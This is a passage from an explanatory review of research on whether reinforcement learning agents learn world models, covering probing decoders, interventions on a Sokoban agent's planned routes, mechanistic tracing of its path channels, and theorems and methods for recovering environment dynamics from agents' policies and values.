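Missing velocities might explain why image-based rollouts are worse. Supplying the velocities improved LRC considerably for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. It didn't help DreamerV3, but DreamerV3's velocity error barely changed, from 9.5% to 8.1%. The extra information apparently had little effect on DreamerV3's encoding, so this result is weak evidence about whether better velocities would have improved its predictions.

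Reward hardly benefited. It changed little for TD-MPC2, rose only from 151 to 178 for LeWorldModel, and fell for DreamerV3.

Images also present the true state in a complicated format. To study this separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through up to three layers of reversible mixing before giving it to the models. The mixing lost no information and didn't change the physics. LeWorldModel's LRC and reward both declined with more layers. It solved the task with zero or one layer, but not with two or three.

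The position decoder's error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two. Both errors seem very low, yet the model succeeded with one layer and failed with two. The small increase in position error may not have caused the failure, since velocities also became harder to decode. But the comparison shows that researchers can't decide in advance that an error of 1% or 2% is low enough.

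Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as a general conclusion about world models. They studied three models in simple environments with no randomness, and leave open what happens in random, discrete or much larger ones. Applying their first condition to a random environment would mean comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. Their second condition is also demanding, because it requires a model to distinguish every environment state, even when the differences don't matter for the task.

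### How a model generalises

LRC tests whether a model predicts correctly, but a model can predict very well without learning the rules researchers have in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for those rules with what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they train a network on new tasks and examine how it generalises from a few examples. Unlike an ordinary decoder experiment, this changes the network's weights.

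For the toy ball, the test would begin by giving each of the 18 states a random label, 0 or 1. Researchers would show the network some histories with the label of the state each one ends in, train it briefly on these, and ask it to label new histories. They would then repeat this with many different sets of random labels, starting each time from a fresh copy of the network. If the network organises histories by the ball's state, it should meet two requirements:

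- Histories that end in the same state should get the same label, even if someone held the ball in one of them and not in the other.
- Histories that end in different states should often get different labels.

Vafa and colleagues score both requirements on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every history the same label would score 1 on the first requirement and fail the second.

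In one of their tests, which closely resembles the ball's row of cells, networks learned to predict sequences of left, right and stay moves along a line of five positions. Every type of network always chose a legal move. But on the two requirements, a transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In the board game Othello, a transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Its score for treating identical boards alike was 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that started from random weights. The trained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it had only needed to predict moves. An agent trained on reward could similarly group states that call for the same action.

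In the best-known test, a transformer predicted the positions of planets with an R-squared above 0.9999, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

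Liu and colleagues argue that this failure was partly due to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, linear decoders recovered the force with an R-squared of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R-squared for the force fell to about 0.9, but the decoders recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly.

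The second network seems to have learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's description of forces. It also made more accurate long-range predictions. A network that fails a test for one set of rules may therefore still have learned another coherent set. However, this evidence comes from decoders, so it doesn't show how the network makes its predictions.

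Like a decoder, the inductive bias probe requires researchers to specify the world model they are looking for. The result also depends on how many labelled examples they use to train the network. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for treating identical boards alike and 0.36 for distinguishing different ones. With 500, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. A single pair of scores would therefore be hard to interpret, so researchers testing a reinforcement learning agent should compare the agent with an initially untrained network, using several different numbers of examples.

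## Whether the agent uses what is decoded

An agent's internal states can accurately encode information about the environment that doesn't affect what the agent does. Its network may pass some information along only because nothing in training removed it. Other information may serve only the value estimate. Many agents compute their policy and value estimate from the same layers, but after training they use only the policy to choose actions. A decoder can read such information as easily as information that guides behaviour, so to test whether the agent uses what is decoded, researchers need to change the internal state and see how the agent responds.

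### How an intervention works

Suppose the ball agent sees only the ball's position and earns a reward for pressing a button whenever the ball is heading left. A linear decoder recovers the ball's direction from the agent's internal state. While the ball is heading right, the researchers shift the activations along the decoder's weights until the decoder's output is "left". If the agent uses the encoded direction, it should now press the button.

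The prediction has to be this specific because damage to a network also changes behaviour. Zhang's steering test on IRIS measured only how much the output changed, so almost any shift would probably have passed. Random shifts of the same length should make the agent press the button much less often.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The shift may have been too small to matter, or so large that it pushed the activations outside the range in which the network works normally. The network may also store the direction in two places, and the decoder may read one copy while the policy uses the other.

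### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind on a model-free agent. Their Sokoban agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board. The network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers before each move.

The researchers trained decoders to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode had ended.

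The smallest decoders were linear and received only the 32 activations at the square in question, so they needed 160 weights to choose among five possible answers. Larger ones received the surrounding 3-by-3 patch and had 1,440 weights. The decoders were trained on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 steps) and tested on 1,000 episodes from separate levels (about 26,000 steps), so neighbouring frames could not leak between the training and test sets.

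On most squares the correct answer is "never", so Bush and colleagues used F1 scores instead of accuracy. For the answer "left", F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the decoder's "left" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true "left" squares that it labels "left". Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so the rarer directions count as much as "never". The table gives macro F1 calculated from the published scores for each answer.

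| Decoder's input | Agent's steps, one square | Agent's steps, 3-by-3 patch | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

### What the baseline could see

The observation baseline had little chance of doing well. Its input is the contents of a single square, so it has to make the same prediction for every box that isn't yet on a target. Its F1 was zero for up, down and left. It seems to have predicted "right" for every box not yet on a target, and 27% of its "right" predictions were correct, about the same as guessing among four directions.

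The agent's activations at a given square can depend on the whole board. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so information can travel one square per layer. The network applies nine layers before each move, and no two squares are more than seven apart horizontally or vertically. The decoder's input may therefore summarise all 64 squares, while the baseline it is compared with receives only one square or nine.

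Bush and colleagues also tried patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares. The baseline improved considerably as its patch grew, while the decoders on the agent's activations barely improved. The researchers conclude that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square, and the result supports this well. But it also confirms that the small patch size limited the baseline's performance. Even a 7-by-7 patch covers only 16 squares of the board when its centre is in a corner, and never more than 49.

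The baseline received the entire board only when predicting the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly worse than the probe there, so Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan by listing its actions in order. A map of future pushes shows where each box will go but often not which box the agent will push first.

A fairer baseline for the maps would be a nonlinear network that takes the whole board as input. Sokoban is fully observable and has no randomness, so a large enough network could probably learn to predict the agent's pushes very well. The original result would still be meaningful, because that network would have to work out the routes itself. A linear decoder with 160 weights can't do this from 32 activations unless the agent's network has already computed most of the route. The architecture alone is also unlikely to explain the decoders' scores,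 because they rose as the agent trained, mostly early on.

The decoded maps predict the agent's own behaviour as well as the environment, which matters for the claim about dynamics. In a post about the study, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush accepts that the agent has no "true world model" in the sense of approximating the full dynamics. Bush argues that its internal state can still serve as a world model, because the agent can use it to lay out possible actions and predict their effects on the boxes.

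### Better plans with more computation

If the agent builds its plan step by step, extra time before the first move should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks of computation per episode. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over these ticks, although the agent's training did not explicitly reward this.

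They also built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which contains another box and target. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

Agents of this type also seem to delay in order to gain time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. Most of these cycles began in the first few steps of an episode. Making the agent wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early cycles and let it solve an additional 4.7% of levels.

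Decoding may become more accurate after more ticks simply because information about a box at the far end of a corridor takes time to spread through the network, and takes longer when the corridor is longer. These results are also consistent with a search for a good plan, but they don't show that the agent compares alternative plans or follows the decoded one.

### Sending the agent the long way round

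To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The intervention added a decoder's weights for one answer to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of 32 activations at the square and w is the list of 32 weights for that answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

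The table compares five trained decoders with five random ones whose weights are scaled to a similar overall size. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Intervention | Layer | Trained decoders | Random decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
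| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained decoders did better in every row, but the random ones often succeeded too. The random decoders' large standard deviations suggest that some random directions worked on many levels and others on almost none. Random directions probably worked partly because the intervention disturbed every square of the short route at every step, and many kinds of disturbance there might make the agent avoid it. In the layer where the trained decoders had a 56% success rate, the random ones had 31.5%, so the 56% is weaker evidence than it would seem without that comparison. The most convincing result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random directions almost never worked.

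When the researchers left the short route alone and changed only the start of the long one, success fell, and it fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. The high success rates for the agent's route therefore depended heavily on marking the short route as "never".

In a further experiment, the intervention improved the agent's play, which is harder to explain as damage. The experiment used 200 levels with corridors like those described above, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding a direction at the corridor entrance, at the box, or at both let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, changing only the box's planned direction worked no better than a random change, but changing only the agent's planned step was highly successful.

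### Readable information with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues measured decoding and use side by side in their own agent. When they added a fixed multiple of a decoder's weights, the agent began to act at random. They therefore calculated the smallest change that would raise the decoder's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

Here h is the list of activations and p is the list of the decoder's weights. If the output h·p is below α, the formula moves the activations along p just far enough for the output to reach α. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged.

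The table shows how well each decoder predicted the agent's behaviour and how often the agent followed the intervention.

| Decoded target | F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

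The agent would not push a box against a wall if that obviously made the level unsolvable. To allow for this in the best-case figures, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three directions that the box would not normally have taken and counted a success if any of them worked. Three attempts make a success by chance more likely, so a random control would need the same rule.

The decoders for the agent's steps and for the next box have similar F1 scores, not far below that of the decoder for box pushes. Yet only intervening on the representation of box pushes strongly affects the agent's behaviour. A decoder can therefore have an F1 score of 74% even when the corresponding intervention almost always fails.

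The 7.1% for the agent's steps is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different situations. Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent had to choose a path to walk, and they kept changing the activations along a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged over ordinary play, where the plan for the boxes often determines the agent's next step.

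Results from two simple levels support this explanation. In one, the agent had two equally good paths to a box, and changing its planned steps before the first move determined which path it took. In the other, the box had two equally good routes, and only changing the box's planned direction had an effect. The agent apparently relies on its own planned path mainly when the plan for the boxes leaves the choice open, and an average over all situations hides this.

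The agent also revises a plan that researchers impose on it. On an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a winding route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped intervening, it switched to a simpler route with fewer turns. A single-step intervention might not have shown the effect.

### Tracing the mechanism

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the same agent's plan without a decoder. A channel is one of the 32 activations that each layer has at every square, so the three layers have 96 channels in all. The researchers inspected them one by one and identified 59 that show where the agent or a box will go. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there.

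The researchers then tested whether the agent needs these path channels to remember its plan. At each step, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The path channels outnumber the others, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

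Changing the path channels directly also controlled the agent's steps better than using the decoder did, with a success rate of 53.2% compared with 20.7%. For box pushes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a decoder gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only happen to vary with the plan, and that changing those channels has no useful effect.

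The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from four channels that hold the agent's next action. This is unsurprising because the network's output layers read the action from them. Control over these channels shows only how the agent carries out a decision it has already made.

### A learned rule for moving boxes

The weights between the path channels are more informative about the dynamics claim. When the "box right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate the same channel one square further right, where a box pushed right would land. Repeating this extends the route square by square. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets. A third set passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn a corner. These weights are smaller, which biases the agent towards continuing straight.

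Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from extending through those squares. The same weights then carry the negative values back along the route and erase it, so that an alternative can form. If the channels for two directions are both active at one square, they suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

These weights encode part of the environment's dynamics, namely that a push moves a box one square unless a wall blocks it. Because the rule is in the network's own weights, this evidence avoids the main objection to decoding future states, which is that the decoder may have learned the rule instead of the network. For the same reason, a decoder trained on activations would not have found the rule directly. The rule is also more than a record of the agent's habits, since the network extends routes that it later abandons.

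Taufeeque and colleagues tested the rule by making predictions that would be odd under any other account:

- If negative values at walls erase bad routes, making those values positive should preserve the routes. In tests on 512 levels, this worked 85.1% of the time for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9% for short-term ones. In one level, the agent's plan then ran straight through a wall.
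- If the first strong connection wins, the agent should sometimes prefer a longer route. The researchers started the network with two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.
- If routes fade as they grow, stronger weights should help on large boards. Multiplying the weights that carry the plan forward by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before.

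The experiment with the two routes also shows that the agent's internal criterion differs from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because it completes them sooner. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a goal may differ from the one its designers trained it on, though in this agent the difference is harmless.

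Four more training runs produced similar channels and weights, so the mechanism was not specific to one run. It may still depend on the architecture, whose grid of activations matches the board and whose layers pass information between neighbouring squares. The explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels and don't know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

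### An intention that could be decoded but not changed

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), a blog post that builds on the Sokoban study, reports a less clear result from a small experiment with two agents. The agents shared a grid of 9 by 7 squares with three corridors. Each had a goal at the end of a corridor and lost reward if it collided with the other. Neither could see the other's goal, so each had to infer it from the other's movements.

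The author trained linear decoders to predict the partner's corridor from one agent's internal state. The macro F1 was 0.344 at the start, about what guessing among three corridors would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step. The author then scaled the decoder's weights for a chosen corridor to match the overall size of the agent's activations and added them to those activations. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but didn't change its path. Only the weights for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, by a factor of 1.35.

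The author suspects that the policy uses a different part of the internal state from the decoder. The decoder uses whatever best predicts the corridor, while the policy may use many weak signals spread across the activations. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the decoder relied on the partner's position. By the fifth step, the partner's movements may have made its corridor obvious, and the post reports no decoder trained on the observation alone for comparison. The agent's internal state could then contain what the agent sees without separately representing the partner's intent.

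The other is that a changed belief should not have redirected the agent, because the agent still had to reach its own goal at the end of its own corridor. Knowing where its partner was going would help it avoid a collision, perhaps by waiting, but would not give it a reason to choose another corridor. A better test would check whether a false belief about the partner made the agent wait or move ahead when the two were about to meet.

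The author also cautions that both agents used the same network weights, so the decodable intent might come from this sharing rather than from the agent inferring it by watching its partner. Training the agents separately would remove this doubt.

A second attempt used agents trained on the cooking game Overcooked, whose internal state was a single list of 64 numbers. Adding the decoder's weights for "dish" to this list reduced the team's score by 20 points. The author could not tell why, because the list had no separate place for each part of the kitchen. Many kinds of damage could lower a score, so this drop is much weaker evidence that the agents use what is decoded than seeing an agent take a predicted route.

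### Removing information instead of changing it

Another common test removes the decoder's direction and checks whether performance falls. If w is the list of the decoder's weights scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

One test alters the network's activations so that the decoder gives the same output for every state. *Refit the Probe* shows that the information may still be in the network afterwards, so neither a drop in performance nor the lack of one establishes whether the network needs it.

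Suppose the ball agent stores the ball's direction in each of two units, and the decoder uses only the first. Removing the decoder's direction from the internal state erases the first unit and leaves the second intact. If the policy uses the first unit, the agent fails even though its internal state still contains the ball's direction. If the policy uses the second, the agent still performs perfectly even though it depends on the ball's direction. The result shows which copy the policy uses, but not whether the agent needs the information.

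Training a new decoder on the altered activations is a simple way to check the removal. In a small sequence model that tracked whether the number of 1s was odd or even, a new decoder was 98.8% accurate after the removal, compared with 98.7% for the original decoder. In another model, which tracked how deeply brackets were nested, both decoders were perfect, even though removing the single direction had reduced the model's accuracy on the task by almost a third.

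A more thorough method trains a linear decoder, removes the direction it finds, and repeats until no new linear decoder does better than guessing. Removing many directions damages a network whatever they contain, so the control is to remove the same number of random directions.

This changed the conclusion for two of the tasks, the odd-or-even task and one that involved tracking the order of three items. Removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the models hardly used the information. Removing all the directions found by the repeated method eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated no more than 4%.

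In one training run of the tenth combination, the information did seem unused. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear decoder at that layer was right 51.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet the model still solved the task. The model therefore can't have needed the information in a linear form at that layer.

In the bracket task, a new decoder still did better than chance after 100 of the layer's 128 directions were removed, and removing 100 random directions also badly hurt performance. Removing 32 directions gave a clearer result for the transformer, which lost 83% of its accuracy above chance when the directions came from decoders and 4% when they were random. Information encoded nonlinearly could also survive the removal. The removed directions may carry other information too, so a fall in performance doesn't prove that the agent used the decoded quantity.

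With the two agents in the corridors, researchers could use this method to remove from one agent's internal state everything a linear decoder can read about its partner's goal. If the agent relies on that information to avoid its partner, it should then collide more often than when they remove the same number of random directions, but it should still head for its own corridor.

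## What an agent trained on reward needs to know

If a decoder fails to recover some fact about the environment, the experiment may have gone wrong, or the agent may never have needed the fact. Judging which is more likely requires some idea of what an agent should learn from reward training. One argument is that an agent keeps only the information that affects its reward, and another is that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works. Both can be right because they apply to agents with different tasks.

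### Only what affects reward

Suppose the toy ball always rolls and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the ball reaches either end of the row. The ball takes five steps to reach cell 9 from (4, right) and five steps to reach cell 0 from (5, left), so these two states have the same value. The same is true of the two states in every other mirror-image pair. An agent could therefore estimate value perfectly by counting down to the next arrival, without representing which end the ball is heading for. A model that only counts down is value-equivalent to the full dynamics, meaning that both lead to the same values, so reward alone does not favour the more detailed model.

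Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Decoders could recover the board from its activations, but a version trained to play good moves seemed to have a much worse model of the board. In an online discussion of an analysis of Othello-GPT, one reader suggested building in a board model by training a network on legal moves, freezing it, and adding new layers that learn to play well. The researcher who wrote the analysis replied that the new layers might not use the frozen model if simpler rules of thumb worked.

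Another commenter expected the plan to fail as training approached perfection. In a game without chance or hidden information, a fully trained agent would ignore every part of the board that doesn't affect the result. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, an optimal agent would learn only to press it. Real chess endgame databases contain perfect moves but no concepts that a person would recognise as a model of chess.

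A third participant doubted that this limit matters for real systems. Training normally stops well short of it, and many different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some with a world model and some with rules of thumb. The commenter who had raised the limit largely agreed about complex tasks, and expected a large language model controlling a robot to keep most of its knowledge. A smaller, faster model distilled from it might not, and would then be harder to inspect.

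The button example proves that an agent can earn the maximum reward without a model, but it doesn't prove that training removes a model the network already has. The Othello evidence is also indirect, because both versions learned by predicting recorded moves. Agents trained on reward provide better evidence. Lambrechts and colleagues' recurrent networks lost information about irrelevant variables as they learned, and DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite poor rollouts.

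An optimal policy for one task reveals something about the environment, but far too little to reconstruct it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Unless the reward is the same in every state, learning the optimal policy gives this observer n log₂ m bits about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With the ball's 18 states and two actions, that is 18 bits, one for each state's choice between rolling and holding. Specifying where each of the 36 combinations of state and action leads would take about 150 bits, if each could lead to any of the 18 states. The network's internal states may contain more information about the environment than its policy reveals.

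### What many goals require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices determine a model of its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its dynamics never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
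- The agent observes the whole environment state. Its policy takes the goal as an input and involves no randomness.
- Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then give an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

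|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the estimate is off by at most 0.065 if the agent performs optimally on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the maximum error rises to 0.092. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error is 0.0045 even for an optimal agent. This is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

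Researchers can recover these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose gusts of wind sometimes stop the ball, so that it moves on from (4, right) with a probability of 0.7. Researchers who don't know this number give the agent a goal that involves letting the ball roll from (4, right) ten times, returning there between tries. The agent can bet that the ball will move on in at most r of the ten tries, or in more than r. It chooses the first bet by holding the ball on its first step and the second by letting it roll.

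The researchers repeat the question for every r from 0 to 10. The probability that the ball moves at most six times is 0.35, so for r = 6 an optimal agent bets on more than six. The probability that it moves at most seven times is 0.62, so for r = 7 the agent switches to betting on at most seven. The researchers can work out from this switch alone that the ball moves on with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries would narrow the range.

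This argument requires goals that involve a sequence of steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal concerns only the next state, an optimal agent's choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes the assumptions further to allow agents that see only part of the environment, and random policies if δ is below one half. It also shows that, for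 deterministic policies, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough.

### A model that no internal state contains

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but the model need not be anywhere a decoder could read it. Suppose the ball agent has memorised a table of first actions, "roll" for r up to 6 and "hold" from 7 upward, along with a routine for returning to (4, right). It answers all the questions correctly, and the researchers can estimate the probability from the point where the table switches from "roll" to "hold". But while the agent answers any one question, its internal state may contain only the ball's state, the goal and the chosen action.

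Richens and colleagues point out that the policy is computed from the activations, so the activations must encode the model too. This applies to the activations from all the goals taken together. A decoder experiment usually records one task at a time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the activations from a single task encode the model.

The extension to partly hidden environments holds even when all states look identical to the agent. The agent can then reach the goals in the proof by acting at random after its first step, and it only needs to know which bet is better. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* explains that the goals refer to true states, so the agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment. A penalty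 for slowness might also make the result false.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. They add that their method can miss knowledge a decoder would find, because an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a Sokoban agent, which faces a new layout in every level but has only one kind of goal.

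### Recovering dynamics from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's values instead of its choices. Many agents learn a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Accurate Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)],

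where r(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′ and V(s′) is the value of being there. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, uses experience of the environment to find Q-values that satisfy this equation. The method of Letcher and colleagues, P-learning, keeps a trained agent's Q-values fixed and searches for the transition probabilities that satisfy it.

For example, an environment might have two states, with a door either open or shut. The agent's only action is to push, and each push on the shut door opens it with an unknown probability p. Once open, the door stays open. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the door open, and γ is 0.5. After training, the agent assigns a value of 2 to the open door and 1.5 to the shut one. Its Q-value for pushing the shut door is also 1.5.

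If a push opens the door, the result is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the door stays shut, the result is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The Bellman equation for pushing the shut door is therefore

1.5 = 2p + 0.75(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. The agent may never have represented this number, but no other probability fits its values.

The calculation fails if both outcomes are worth the same, because p then drops out of the equation. With the ball that earns rewards at both ends, (4, right) and (5, left) have the same value, so the agent's values can't show which of them follows (3, right). A third possible outcome, such as the door jamming halfway, adds a second unknown probability, and one equation isn't enough to determine both. Training the agent on another goal, with a different reward, can provide a second equation.

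Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals are enough for Q-values to determine an environment's dynamics. In a finite deterministic environment, exact Q-values for one goal are enough for almost every possible reward function. The ball with rewards at both ends is one of the exceptions. In a random environment, as many goals as there are states are enough, again for almost every choice of rewards. Q-values for one goal under many policies and discount factors cannot always replace Q-values for more goals.

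P-learning avoids the main objection to decoders, which is that they could learn the dynamics from recorded transitions instead of from the agent. It uses no real transitions, only the agent's Q-values and policy, the known rewards and a sample of states.

### P-learning in practice

In Reacher, agents learned to bring the tip of a jointed arm to four positions. Their Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals the agents had never practised. One of these was to reach a particular angular velocity, whereas the original goals were all positions. The new policies were close to optimal on all three.

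The planning result is more convincing than the tiny prediction error. The extracted model predicts the next state by adding a correction to the current one. This correction starts near zero, so the model begins close to the persistence baseline, which predicts no change and can still have a small error. But a policy trained in a model where nothing moves would not learn to reach anything. Agents that earned more reward also tended to have more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error across 42 network sizes.

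The evidence from MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, is harder to interpret. One agent was trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues infer that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model. But the two models shared most of their errors, and those errors may have come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both. Applying P-learning to an untrained agent would help show how much the procedure contributes to the shared errors.

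FourRooms is a grid of 68 cells in four connected rooms. The table shows how well policies trained in the extracted model did on two new goals.

| Version | Training goals | Reward on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy: half of all moves go off course by 90° | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

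In the teleporting version, the theory guarantees success only with 68 goals, so 20 is surprisingly few. The researchers made the method's task easier in the other two versions. In the deterministic one, they subtracted a random amount from the reward in each cell so that cells at the same distance from the goal would have different values. In the windy one, they built in the fact that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, which left 5 possible next cells instead of 68.

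P-learning requires Q-values, and its theory doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe. The method also shows what someone could calculate from the agent, which may be more than the agent itself calculates. The Reacher agent, for example, chose actions by comparing Q-values for its four position goals. Only a new policy, trained in the extracted model, applied the information to velocities.

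### A rule about reward

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent trained on a single reward function. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. The researchers edited the agent's observation and checked whether its value estimate changed as the game's rules imply. Because this test needs no decoder, any rule reflected in the value estimate must come from the agent.

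The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent had the pickaxe, faced a diamond and was about to collect its first one. They made copies of each state without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. The original had the highest value of the four in 3,330 cases, or 95.61%, compared with 25% for random rankings. The same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.67% of cases. In a test with plants, which the agent can eat only when ripe, the state with a ripe plant had a higher value than the one with an unripe plant in 99.31% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

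An agent can pass the diamond test without connecting the diamond to the pickaxe, because a value function that added a separate bonus for each would also rank the original highest. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water. In 98.47% of 9,473 states, with the agent's health low, visible water added more value when the agent's water level was empty than when it was full.

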